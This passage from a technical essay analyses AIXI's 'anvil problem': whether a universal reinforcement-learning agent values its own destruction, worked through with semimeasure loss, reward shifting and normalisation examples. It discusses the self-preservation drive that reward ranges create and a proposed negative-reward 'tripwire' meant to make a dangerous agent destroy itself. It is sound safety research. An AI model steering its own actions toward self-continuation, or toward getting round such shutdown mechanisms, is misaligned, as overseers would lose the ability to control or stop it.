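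The theorem depends on the recursive value function. Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon used the older iterative function, which counts rewards only in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment that has two actions. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. The iterative function assigns $\alpha$ a value of 0, because no history that begins with $\alpha$ lasts for ever, so the agent picks $\beta$ and receives $\varepsilon$ instead of 1. In the partner environment, the history after $\alpha$ continues as an endless sequence of death-percepts, so the iterative function counts the 1. Since the value of $\alpha$ differs between the two environments, Theorem 5 fails for the iterative function.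 The defence therefore applies only to AIXI with the recursive function, which Leike adopts as his main definition in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

### Certain death at zero

Because death has value 0, the proofs of when an agent avoids it are only a few lines long. Martin and colleagues derive these results for AIμ, which knows the true environment, so that they don't depend on the agent's ignorance.

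Their Lemma 6 concerns an action $a'$ with a loss of 1, which means certain and immediate death. The probabilities of the possible percepts after $a'$ add up to 0, and none is negative, so each is 0. Every term in the value function has one of these probabilities as a factor, so $V^\pi_\mu(h a') = 0$, whatever the rewards are and whatever actions the policy would choose next.

Theorem 7 adds that if rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ will not take $a'$. Like all the paper's results about AIμ, it assumes that after any history, at least one available action $\bar a$ has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, the value of $\bar a$ must be positive. The value of $a'$ is 0, and AIμ picks the action with the highest value, so it won't pick $a'$. AIμ will therefore avoid the anvil if it knows that the anvil would end its percepts at once.

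The paper sets aside cases where the assumption fails, on the ground that the agent then has no interesting decision to make. In one such case, no action will ever earn any reward again. Death and survival then both have value 0, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides whether the agent lives, which might still matter to a designer.

Theorem 7 covers only death that is both certain and immediate. An agent may still choose an action that kills it if a reward arrives first. With discounts of $2^{-t}$, a single reward of 1 followed by death is worth $1/2$, so AIμ prefers it to an endless life with a reward of 0.4 per cycle, which is worth 0.4. If dropping the anvil gives a reward of 1 while it falls and the percepts stop only in the next cycle, AIμ may drop it knowing the outcome, because the rewards it would lose by dying are worth less than the one it gains.

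For AIXI itself the theorem's premise never holds. Some program in the mixture prints any given next percept, so $\xi$ always leaves that percept a little probability and $L_\xi$ is never exactly 1. The same reasoning still yields a useful bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value of the present and future after any percept is at most 1, and so

$$V^\pi_\xi(h a_t) \;\le\; \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h a_t) \;=\; 1 - L_\xi(h a_t).$$

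If AIXI assigns a 99% probability to receiving no reward after an action, it values that action at no more than 0.01, even if the action would earn the maximum value of 1 under every remaining hypothesis. AIXI therefore avoids the action whenever it values another action at more than 0.01.

When rewards are instead bounded and negative, Theorem 8 shows that AIμ will take an action that leads to certain immediate death if one exists. Death still has value 0, while any other action has negative value because it leaves some chance of receiving further percepts, all of which carry negative rewards. The paper opens with Hume's remark that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation, a description that fits every possible life of an agent whose rewards are all negative.

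The paper introduces this result as one about "non-positive" rewards, and elsewhere describes it as about rewards between $-1$ and 0. Both descriptions are slightly too broad because they include 0. If an action secures a reward of exactly 0 in every cycle, it has the same value as death, and AIμ has no reason to prefer dying.

### Why adding a constant to the rewards matters

Reinforcement-learning researchers normally put the zero point of the reward scale wherever is convenient. Adding 5 to every reward raises every policy's value by 5, so the best policy stays the same. Leike and Hutter allow this rescaling only where the environment is a proper measure.

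The reason for their condition is easy to see once survival has a symbol. Let $S^\pi(h)$ be the share of the remaining discount weight that policy $\pi$ can expect to live through:

$$S^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k \cdot \Pr(\text{a percept arrives in every cycle from } t \text{ to } k).$$

Now add a constant $b$ to every reward. The agent collects the extra $b$ only in cycles it lives to see, so the new value is

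$$V^\pi(h) + b\, S^\pi(h).$$

Under a proper measure, $S^\pi(h)$ is 1 for every policy, so shifting all rewards by a constant changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves the ranking. With semimeasure loss, $S^\pi(h)$ can differ between policies, so raising all rewards favours policies that live longer, and lowering them favours policies that die sooner.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is an example. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 with a loss of $1/2$. Always playing 1 has $S = 1$, and always playing 2 has $S = 1/3$. Adding $b$ to every reward makes their values $1 + b$ and $(2 + b)/3$.

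| Added to every reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always playing 1 | Value of always playing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

The preference changes at $b = -1/2$, where both rewards are still positive, so it doesn't depend only on the sign of the rewards. Theorems 7 and 8 describe two extreme cases. Between these extremes, the agent accepts more danger as its ordinary rewards get closer to 0. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number still doesn't change the agent's preferences, because it leaves 0 where it was.

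The fault disappears if the designer models death explicitly. In the partner environment $\mu'$, the death-percept has its own reward, so adding $b$ to every reward raises every value by $b$. In $\mu$, death has no explicit reward to change, and Martin and colleagues point out that its implicit reward stays at 0 while the others shift. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual choice, and the best when they lie between $-1$ and 0. They say that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself.

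They suggest that this could serve as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it crosses some danger line. Existing proposals require someone to specify that line in a way a clever system cannot get around. An agent with negative rewards would not need such a line, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. They also warn that computable agents may not behave like the incomputable ones in their theorems.

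The anvil problem also weakens the proposal, because an agent that is mistaken about what kills it is as unreliable at suicide as at self-preservation. Negative rewards make the agent want its percepts to end. But if it expects to keep receiving percepts after an anvil crushes its hardware, as Bensinger thinks AIXI would, it won't see crushing the hardware as an escape, and the tripwire may never work.

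### Which events end the percepts

Theorem 5 refutes the simplest form of the charge, that AIXI has no hypothesis on which it ceases to exist. On some of its hypotheses the percepts end, and AIXI loses every later reward. The theorem also answers an objection in Bensinger's dialogue. Xia proposes training AIXI with rewards to protect its hardware, and the reply is that once AIXI has smashed itself, it is too late to punish it. If AIXI foresees its death, no later punishment is needed, because it already excludes the lost rewards when it evaluates the plan.

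Martin and colleagues conclude more broadly that an agent can reason about death effectively without explicitly representing it. How effectively depends on which histories its hypotheses treat as fatal, which the proofs do not establish. Theorem 5 holds equally for a program that stops writing when the anvil lands and for one that goes on producing camera images and rewards, and it gives no reason why AIXI's weight should be on the program that stops. A program that treats the anvil as harmless and stops writing when the robot first turns left is also, by the definition, a hypothesis about death. Wyeth and Hutter, who call the death reading "mainstream", know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

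AIXI also can't learn from a hypothesis with the right losses that its own hardware is at stake. If the anvil crushes the computer but spares the camera and the reward sensor, they keep sending signals down a cable to the wreck, while the motors' idle signal takes the place of actions. Percepts still arrive, so under the definition the agent has not died. If instead the cable is cut and the computer keeps running, the agent counts as dead. In most real accidents the computer would be destroyed and the percepts would stop together, and then the difference wouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about reward. But AIXI would have learned only that percepts stop after certain events, not that those events destroy the machine that does its reasoning.

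In conversation with Wyeth, Hutter has consistently maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil on itself. His reason, which does not come from the 2016 theorems, is that people who believed in a soul separate from the body mostly got along fine. Wyeth disagreed for some time, until the two found that they had different ideas of how AIXI should act on off-policy histories.

The comparison with people leaves out pain. A dualist pulls her hand out of the fire whatever she believes about her soul. AIXI has no such reflex unless its engineers build a substitute, for instance by lowering the reward whenever its body is at risk. AIXI could then learn to avoid small injuries long before it had a good model of its own machinery. But it would still have to infer from those injuries that a much larger one ends all reward, because it could not learn this by being destroyed.

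## Which premises the argument needs

The charge against AIXI joins a claim about what its hypotheses contain to a claim about what it would do. It is easy to refute one and suppose that the other has fallen too. Taken apart, the argument uses four premises:

- P1: AIXI's hypotheses are percept-only. Each gives probabilities for percepts given actions, with no account of what produces the actions.
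- P2: AIXI plans as if its action channel were immortal. Whatever it chooses reaches the world, and in every later cycle it will still be there to choose the best action.
- P3: Every hypothesis is a measure, so percepts never stop.
- P4: Hypotheses that predict low reward after the smash carry too little weight to matter.

From these, critics draw two conclusions:

- C1: On no hypothesis does the agent cease to exist.
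- C2: The agent treats smashing its own hardware as harmless.

P1 and P2 come straight from AIXI's definition. P3 is false of AIXI, and P4 is in dispute.

The meaning of C1 depends on how "cease" is read. Here it means that the interaction ends because no further percept arrives, which a percept-only hypothesis can express. On a stricter reading, it means that the agent's own computation stops. C1 then follows directly from P1, because a percept-only hypothesis has no term for that computation. Bensinger had the stricter reading in mind when he denied that a halting program describes a world without AIXI. But C2 is harder to derive from the stricter C1, since an agent can expect to lose every later reward even on a hypothesis that leaves out its computation.

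### From percept-only hypotheses to endless percepts

P1 alone does not imply C1, as the following counterexample shows. Suppose there is a single percept $e$ and two actions, "work" and "smash". Let $\nu$ give $e$ probability 1 after "work" and probability 0 after "smash". This hypothesis is percept-only and easy to compute, so it is in AIXI's class. Under $\nu$, the percepts end as soon as the agent smashes its hardware.

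P1 prevents AIXI from distinguishing a working agent from a wrecked one whose sensors still run, but it allows percepts to stop. Wyeth and Hutter note that any environment becomes a distribution over whole histories once we add probabilities for the actions, and that any action probabilities will do. Take an environment in which percepts continue after the smash. We could add that the robot carries on working 99% of the time, or that its motors receive only an idle signal 99% of the time because nothing is left to drive them. Both joint models contain the same environment. AIXI has only the environment, so it cannot give one of these accounts more weight than the other.

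Adding P3 removes that room, and a theorem by Wyeth and Hutter makes this step exact. If a semimeasure gives the empty string probability 1, and its missing probability is read as the chance that the sequence ends, then exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences together fits this reading. Under that distribution, the probability that a finite sequence $x$ is the whole sequence equals the probability of reaching $x$ times the conditional loss at $x$.

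Once a policy supplies the actions, the same theorem applies to histories. If a hypothesis is a measure, its loss is 0 everywhere, so each finite history has probability 0 of being the whole history. There are only countably many finite histories, so the probability that any of them is the whole history is also 0. The percepts therefore continue forever with probability 1, which is C1.

When P3 is false, the probability that the percepts end can depend on the policy. In the perilous environment, action 2 ends the percepts with probability 1/2 each time. If an agent always plays 2, its percepts end in the first cycle with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 1/4, in the third with probability 1/8 and so on, for a total probability of 1. If it always plays 1, they end with probability 0. To establish C1, one has to rule out an end to the percepts under every policy, including policies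 the agent would never follow.

P3 isn't sufficient without P1 either. A joint model can be a proper measure, with percepts that go on forever, and still predict that every action after the smash will be the idle signal. Such a model predicts that the agent will stop functioning as an agent, and P1 is needed to exclude it from the class.

The derivation of C1 is valid but unsound for AIXI, because AIXI's mixture has to include semimeasures. It is sound for many simpler agents. Martin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a proper probability measure. C1 is true, for example, of a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all simulators that always return a next frame.

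### Endless percepts need not be pleasant

C1 doesn't imply C2, because a measure can predict a reward of 0 in every cycle after the smash. By Theorem 5, the agent gives that prospect the same value as the end of percepts.

Some commenters under Bensinger's post noticed the gap. Houshalter wrote that AIXI doesn't necessarily drop an anvil on its head, but just doesn't believe that its inputs can ever stop, and compared this to the common human belief in an afterlife. Another commenter, christopherj, imagined an agent whose utility function multiplies everything by zero if a certain computer stops working. Such an agent would behave as though it dreaded death, whether or not it understood the concept. This proposal changes what the agent wants, but doesn't add a hypothesis in which the agent ceases to exist.

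In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI, tries to exploit the same gap by suggesting that the agent start its life in a simulated hell. The agent would then expect to return there if its body were destroyed, so it would behave like an agent that fears annihilation. The reply is that this false belief would either spread into other predictions or fail a test, since AIXI is very good at finding out which of its hypotheses are wrong. Both objections concern only whether AIXI would keep the belief. They are compatible with the belief keeping it away from anvils, so the dialogue allows for an agent for which C1 is true and C2 is false.

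The commenter dankane proposed a more natural route to the same result. AIXI might notice a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs match its own actions. It could make some trivial change to BRAIN, see its actions go astray exactly as expected from that change, and conclude that it affects the world only through this machine. Bensinger agreed that this scenario was reasonable, but objected that BRAIN would always be just a tool to AIXI, which wouldn't expect any modification to destroy its stream of inputs. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect its outputs to stop affecting its inputs, which seems reason enough to be careful.

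Dankane's answer works if rewards are lower when nothing is controlling the robot. A robot that has to act to earn its reward would protect BRAIN as a valuable tool, but it has no reason to if its reward is the same whatever it does. A correct theory of its own hardware would not give it a reason either, because AIXI only maximizes reward.

C2 can also be true when C1 is false. AIXI has hypotheses on which the smash ends its percepts, but they make no difference if their combined weight is one in a billion and the smash brings a decent reward. The inference to C2 therefore depends on P4. P1 and P3 help only by removing the low-reward hypotheses on which percepts stop. They leave the ones on which a dead screen gives no reward forever, so P4 is still needed for these.

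### The anvil decision in numbers

How much weight is too little depends on what the agent stands to gain. Suppose each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The present cycle then carries a tenth of all the remaining weight, and the future carries nine tenths. Working pays 0.5 in every cycle, so its normalised value is 0.5. Smashing pays 1 once, and if it is harmless, the agent goes back to earning 0.5 per cycle. The value of a harmless smash is

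$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

Now let the agent give weight $p$ to hypotheses on which no percept follows the smash, and $1-p$ to hypotheses on which the smash is harmless. In the terms used earlier, $p$ is the mixture's semimeasure loss after "smash". The silent hypotheses contribute nothing, not even the reward of 1, because that reward would have arrived in the missing percept. The agent smashes if

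$$(1-p) \times 0.55 > 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}.$$

Waiting doesn't change $p$, because both kinds of hypothesis predict the same percepts as long as the agent works. So the agent should smash now if smashing is worth more than 0.5, and never if it's worth less.

At $p = 0.05$, the agent reduces the value of smashing from 0.55 to 0.5225 to account for the risk, and still goes ahead. It accepts a one-in-twenty chance of losing everything because the reward is large enough. If one in twenty were the true risk, this would be the right decision by the agent's own standard. So an agent smashing its hardware isn't enough to establish C2. The critic also has to show that $p$ is far lower than the evidence warrants.

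A more patient agent has a lower threshold because it gives more weight to the future rewards it could lose. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the same calculation shows that the agent smashes when $p < (1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. This threshold is 1/3 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 1/101 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

We can translate these thresholds into program lengths, which is where Bensinger located the trouble. Suppose there are just two programs, and the one that falls silent is $n$ bits longer than the one on which the smash is harmless. Then $p = 1/(2^n + 1)$. The agent smashes if the gap is ten bits ($p \approx 0.001$) or four bits ($p = 1/17$), but not if it is three bits ($p = 1/9$). At $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of six bits still deters it.

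A single bit of program length can therefore decide whether P4 holds. A different universal machine could easily add or remove a few bits, and the real mixture has infinitely many programs on each side. Bensinger's argument that stopping takes extra bits supports P4 only if the number of extra bits is large enough for the decision at hand, and he doesn't estimate that number.

### Changing one assumption at a time

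The table changes the example in various ways. In each row, $p$ is the weight on the hypotheses that predict the bad outcome.

| Change to the example | Value of working | Value of smashing | The agent smashes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: no percept follows the smash | 0.5 | 0.55(1 − p) | p < 1/11 |
| The reward of 1 arrives, then percepts stop | 0.5 | 0.55 − 0.45p | p < 1/9 |
| Solomonoff normalisation of the mixture | 0.5 | 0.55 | p < 1 |
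| Zero reward for ever, instead of no percept | 0.5 | 0.55(1 − p) | p < 1/11 |
| A reward of 0.3 for ever, instead of no percept | 0.5 | 0.55 − 0.25p | p < 1/5 |
| 1 added to every reward, no percept still worth 0 | 1.5 | 1.55(1 − p) | p < 1/31 |
| 1 subtracted from every reward, no percept still worth 0 | −0.5 | −0.45(1 − p) | always |
| Zero reward for ever, then 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.5 | −0.45 − 0.55p | p < 1/11 |

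The threshold of 1/9 depends on the recursive value function, which includes a prize that arrives before the percepts stop and so adds $0.1p$ to the value of smashing. Leike and Hutter showed that the older iterative value function excludes such a prize. Under that function, the threshold remains 1/11.

Solomonoff normalisation changes the decision. After the smash, only the percepts predicted by the harmless hypotheses have any probability. Their probabilities sum to $1-p$, and normalisation divides them by $1-p$ so that they sum to 1. At $p = 0.999$, the agent is almost certain that no percept will follow the smash, yet it plans as if one certainly will and values the smash at the full 0.55. The rule fails only at $p = 1$, where it would divide by zero. Normalisation leaves every silent hypothesis in the class, so C1 is still false of the normalised agent, but C2 is true of it in this example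 for every $p$ below 1. Whether AIXI should normalise is a separate dispute about what the missing probability means.

If the bad hypotheses predict a dead screen with zero reward forever, instead of no further percepts, the threshold returns to 1/11. Normalisation doesn't change it, because a dead screen is still a percept and so there is no missing probability to redistribute. A designer who normalises the mixture can therefore still have a cautious agent if the mixture gives enough weight to hypotheses that predict dead screens.

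In the dialogue, Xia argues that an endless null output can be a likely prediction. Her example is the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, where a Solomonoff inductor should take seriously a program that continues with 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that an agent's whole history up to the cliff edge won't look like a tidy countdown, and that in its experience zeros have always eventually given way to ones. He says predicting termination is more like expecting "PINEAPPLE" after 6, 4, 2.

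Xia's example shows that an agent can come to predict a permanent zero by induction without ever having seen one. Bensinger's reply makes it doubtful that ordinary experience would lead an agent that has never been near an anvil to that prediction. Neither estimates $p$, but in the example the agent needs to give a dead screen only one chance in eleven.

The reward that accompanies the dead screen also matters, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify it. KnaveOfAllTrades compared AIXI to an operating system whose specification doesn't cover what to do when a peripheral is removed. What happens next depends on the signals the hardware sends. If the wreck's reward line stays at 0.3, the agent accepts more than twice as much risk as before. If it stays at 0.5, the agent smashes for every $p$ below 1, and if it stays any higher, the agent smashes even at $p = 1$.

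Shifting the rewards produces the most extreme result. With 1 subtracted from every reward, working yields $-0.5$ per cycle. A harmless smash has a value of $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$, which is already better than working, and any chance of silence raises that value further, up to 0 at $p = 1$. The agent therefore smashes regardless of what it believes about the consequences. Subtracting any amount over 0.5 has the same effect. Adding 1 to every reward instead lowers the threshold from 1/11 to 1/31.

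The hypotheses and weights are unchanged. As in Theorem 8, the ordinary rewards have shifted while the value of silence has stayed at 0. In the last row, the bad outcome has its own reward, which shifts with the others, so the threshold stays at 1/11.

### What the immortal action channel adds

The argument so far has not used P2. If percepts stop after the smash, AIXI's assumption that it will choose well in later cycles is harmless, because the formula multiplies the value of those cycles by a probability of zero. P2 matters when the agent keeps receiving percepts but can no longer choose its actions.

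Suppose the anvil spares the sensors and the reward line. After the smash, the environment still gives a reward of 0.5 whenever it receives "work" and nothing when it receives "idle", but the damaged hardware sends only "idle". Smashing therefore yields a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards, for a true value of 0.1. If the damaged hardware chose between the two signals by coin toss, the true value would be $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$. AIXI's formula gives 0.55 in both cases because it selects "work" in every later cycle and assumes that the environment will receive it.

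Even AIμ makes this mistake. It knows from the start the true environment, which here has no semimeasure loss, so every probability it assigns to a percept given an action is correct. It still smashes its hardware at $p = 0$ because it is wrong about which actions will occur. With P2, C2 can therefore follow without P3 or a bias towards short programs. An agent can avoid the mistake if it gives enough weight to an environment that stops rewarding "work" after the smash. Strictly speaking, that environment is a false model, but it leads to the right decision. For AIXI, this again depends on P4.

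Allowing policies that can fail does not repair this. Wyeth and Hutter consider policies that are themselves semimeasures, so that after some histories there is a chance that the agent produces no action. Such a policy could describe dying hardware, but in their framework the agent selects its policy, and they observe that a policy with such gaps is never preferable to one without them. This result assumes that utilities are non-negative and that a history that breaks off has the lowest utility it could still have ended up with. Failure is therefore an option that the agent has no reason to choose. To represent the anvil properly, the framework would have to model failure as something that happens to the agent, whatever the agent prefers.

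### Three claims under one name

"The anvil problem" is a name for three claims that can be true or false separately.

The claim about representation is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it ceases to exist. If ceasing to exist means that the agent's computation stops, P1 makes the claim true. If it means that the agent's percepts stop, the claim is false for AIXI but true for agents that consider only measures.

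The valuation claim is that AIXI assigns the wrong value to what follows the smash, even when it predicts the percepts correctly. P2 supports this claim when the sensors keep working after the hardware that chooses actions is destroyed. The zero point of the rewards and the treatment of missing probability are also matters of valuation, because each can reverse the decision without changing the hypotheses or their weights.

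The claim about learning is that AIXI will never give enough weight to hypotheses in which the smash reduces its reward, no matter how much it observes. This extends P4 to the agent's whole life. The claim cannot apply to AIμ, which never has to learn, so AIμ's mistakes about anvils must come from representation or valuation.

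## Whether missing probability means death

Martin and colleagues, in their defence of AIXI, interpret semimeasure loss as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AIXI to be able to pursue goals other than reward, so they needed a utility for every possible history. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that breaks off, which depends on why it broke off.

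### Why a hypothesis falls silent

On the literal reading, each hypothesis describes a process that might actually be producing the percepts. If its program stops writing output, the world it describes produces no more percepts. Meulemans and colleagues give this as the intended reading of a semimeasure, whose value at $x$ is the probability that the string produced begins with $x$.

On the other reading, the mixture is a practical way to pool predictions, and none of its programs has to be true. A program that stops producing output has only stopped predicting, and the agent's percepts may well continue. Wyeth and Hutter point out that redistributing the missing probability could then improve the mixture's predictions, although they see no canonical way to do it.

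A construction in Leike and Hutter's computability proofs shows that percepts may stop for reasons that have little to do with danger. At a certain point the agent has two actions. Action $\alpha$ brings a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. Action $\beta$ starts a search for a whole number that passes a given test. If there is such a number, the reward is 1 in every later cycle, and if there is none, no further percept arrives. By Martin and colleagues' definition, the agent's survival after $\beta$ therefore depends on the arithmetical question of whether such a number exists.

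AIXI's mixture contains programs like this one as well as programs that model a robot and stop when its sensors would, and the mixture's loss combines the loss from both. In the earlier anvil example, the agent smashes its hardware if the loss after "smash" is below 1/11. Suppose the loss is 0.1, with 0.02 from programs that model the accident and 0.08 from programs stuck in unrelated calculations. On the death reading, the agent counts the whole 0.1 as its probability of death and doesn't smash its hardware, though it would if it counted only the 0.02.

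Probability lost to stuck programs can also push the agent toward smashing. If the loss after "smash" is 0.15, smashing is worth 0.4675 and working is worth 0.5, so the agent works. But if stuck programs also cause a loss of 0.1 after "work" in the present cycle, working is worth only 0.45 and the agent smashes.

Some evidence suggests that loss worsens predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a result about sequences in which a program can predict some of the symbols but not the rest, such as a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. With Solomonoff normalisation, the mixture's probability for the correct even-numbered bits converges to 1, which isn't guaranteed without normalisation. However, the result is about infinite sequences, for which any probability of an ending is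 a mistake, so it can't settle whether a robot's percepts will end when an anvil crushes it.

Wyeth and Hutter claim only that there is no strong argument for interpreting missing probability as the chance of death. They don't rule out that it matches a real chance of death.

### Every way of filling the gap

Their alternative comes from imprecise probability, a theory for agents whose information is too incomplete to fix a single distribution. On this view, a semimeasure gives each event a minimum probability, and the agent is totally ignorant about where the missing probability belongs. The credal set, or core, of a semimeasure $\nu$ contains every probability distribution $p$ for which

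$$p(A) \ge \nu(A) \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

In the earlier environment, the three percepts have probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05, with a loss of 0.1. The credal set allows the missing 0.1 to go to any one percept or to be divided among them. The first percept's probability can then be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. If the percepts carry rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the expected reward in this cycle lies between 0.725 and 0.825.

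To define $\nu(A)$ for events further in the future, Wyeth and Hutter use the extension theorem from the previous section, which turns a semimeasure into a unique probability distribution $P$ over finite and infinite histories together. An event $A$ is a set of infinite histories, and $\nu(A)$ is the probability that $P$ gives to $A$ plus the total probability of the finite histories whose continuations all lie in $A$.

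In the toy semimeasure from the first section, the first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and later bits are fair coin flips. The extension gives the empty sequence probability 1/2. The events "the second bit is 0" and "the second bit is 1" each have $\nu$-probability 1/4, but their union has probability 1 because every infinite sequence has a second bit. Within the credal set, the probability that the second bit is 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4.

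If semimeasure loss is ignorance about which percept comes next, then C1, the conclusion that the agent does not cease to exist on any hypothesis, is true of AIXI. Every distribution in the credal set is over infinite histories, so the percepts never stop under any of them. The defence's argument against C1 relied on hypotheses with semimeasure loss, and it fails on this reading. Whether the agent treats the smash as harmless then depends on how it decides under ignorance.

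### Planning for the worst case

Wyeth and Hutter examine a cautious rule: score each policy by its lowest expected utility over the credal set, then choose the policy with the highest score. The Choquet integral computes that lowest value. For a non-negative utility $f$ it is

$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db.$$

For each level $b$, $\nu(f \ge b)$ is the probability that the agent gets at least $b$ however the gaps are filled. An ordinary probability distribution has no gaps, so the formula gives the usual expected value. An equivalent method, easier to use by hand, is to give each finite history the utility of its worst infinite continuation and then average over all histories, weighted by $P$.

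Their Theorem 11 gives conditions under which this agrees with the value function that Martin and colleagues used. If the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0, the recursive value of a policy equals the Choquet integral of its discounted reward sum. The worst continuation of any history gives a reward of 0 in every later cycle, so the agent keeps the reward it has collected and gets nothing more. Dying has the same value, for the same reason that semimeasure-death is equivalent to a death-state with zero reward.

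So if rewards are non-negative and include 0, an AIXI that plans for the worst makes the same choices whether its designer regards the loss as death or as ignorance. In the anvil example the threshold stays at 1/11. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that viewing semimeasures as imprecise probabilities doesn't in itself justify planning for the worst. An optimistic agent would assume the best continuation wherever probability is missing. If the highest reward is 1, it would value hypotheses that stop predicting at 1 per cycle, and smashing would look better the more hypotheses stopped.

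### The perilous environment

The condition that 0 is a possible reward matters. In the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no loss of probability, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but loses half the remaining probability each time. With discounts of $2^{-t}$, always playing 2 is worth 2/3 under the death reading, and always playing 1 is worth 1.

Now let 1 and 2 be the only possible rewards and score the risky policy by its worst case. The probability that the percepts stop after exactly $k$ cycles is $2^{-(k+1)}$. By then the agent has collected $2(1 - 2^{-k})$. The worst continuation pays 1 in every later cycle, which adds $2^{-k}$ and brings the total to $2 - 2^{-k}$. The Choquet value is therefore

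$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 2^{-(k+1)}\left(2 - 2^{-k}\right) = 2 - \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

Always playing 1 involves no loss, so its value is still 1, and the agent now prefers the risky policy. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value is higher than the recursive value here, but they don't calculate it or mention that using it reverses the agent's choice.

If the lowest possible reward is some other number $c$ between 0 and 1, the risky policy is worth $(2 + 2c)/3$, which exceeds 1 when $c > 1/2$. This holds even if the reward $c$ never occurs. An engineer can make this agent cautious by adding 0 to the list of rewards that the signal can encode, even if no environment ever gives a reward of 0. It is hard to see why an unused code should affect whether a risk is worth taking.

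The worst-case rule does fix another oddity of the death reading, under which adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices. This happens because missing probability still counts as 0 when all the other rewards change. The worst-case rule treats missing probability as receiving the lowest possible reward forever. That reward changes with the others, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the agent's choices stay the same.

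An agent with only negative rewards therefore has no reason to seek silence, because it values silence as the worst possible reward. Martin and colleagues' tripwire is an agent that destroys itself because death is better than any reward it can get. The tripwire works only if the agent treats missing probability as death.

In the anvil problem, the lowest possible reward acts as the reward on a permanently dead screen. If that reward is at least the 0.5 the agent gets for working, the agent smashes at every $p$ below 1.

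### Rewards earned before the end

Even designers who accept the death reading have to decide what happens to rewards the agent has already received. Leike and Hutter compare two value functions that differ on this point. The recursive function is the one used so far. Leaving out the normalising factor $1/\Gamma_t$, the iterative value is

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \sum_{e_{t:m}} \Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k\Big)\, \nu(e_{t:m} \mid h\, a_{t:m}).$$

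The iterative function multiplies each reward by the probability that the history reaches the horizon $m$. The recursive function multiplies it by the probability that the history reaches the cycle in which the reward arrives. Suppose an agent with a horizon of ten cycles and no discounting receives a reward of 1 in each of nine cycles, and then its percepts stop. That history scores 9 under the recursive function and 0 under the iterative one.

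In the perilous environment, an agent that always plays 2 reaches cycle $m$ with probability $2^{-m}$, so its iterative value is the limit of $2(1 - 2^{-m}) \times 2^{-m}$, which is 0. Leike and Hutter say that the iterative function "conditions on surviving forever". This description is loose, because conditioning would normally mean dividing by the probability of survival, which would give this policy a value of 2. The iterative formula leaves out the division, so death cancels every reward the agent has received since it made the plan.

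This can make an agent indifferent to everything. If each cycle carries a loss of one in a thousand whatever the agent does, its chance of reaching cycle $m$ is $0.999^m$, which tends to 0. Every policy then has an iterative value of 0. A recursive agent in the same environment can still tell a good life from a bad one. (AIXI with the iterative function avoids complete indifference because its mixture also contains hypotheses without loss.)

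Leike and Hutter recommend the recursive function mainly because it makes AIXI easier to approximate. A program can converge on a nearly optimal policy for the recursive version, but for some universal machines, no program can do so for the iterative version with an infinite horizon.

The table shows how much the treatment of missing probability matters in the perilous environment.

| Treatment | Always playing 1 | Always playing 2 |
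|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive value | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 1 | 2 |

### Normalisation as a design choice

Solomonoff normalisation picks one distribution from the credal set. After history $h$ and action $a_t$, it replaces the mixture's predictions with

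$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi(e_t \mid h a_t)}{1 - L_\xi(h a_t)}.$$

Normalization removes hypotheses that predict no percept at this step and rescales the rest proportionally so that their total probability is 1. In the perilous environment, the only possible percept after action 2 has probability 1/2, which normalization raises to 1. The agent therefore plans without accounting for the danger, as in the anvil example.

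Normalisation is reasonable for pure prediction. A forecaster's guess doesn't affect whether the sequence continues, so the forecaster loses nothing by assuming there will be a next symbol. Normalisation also never lowers the probability of any string, so the convergence guarantees for computable measures still hold. An agent's actions, however, can differ in how much probability goes missing, and normalisation erases that difference before the agent compares the actions.

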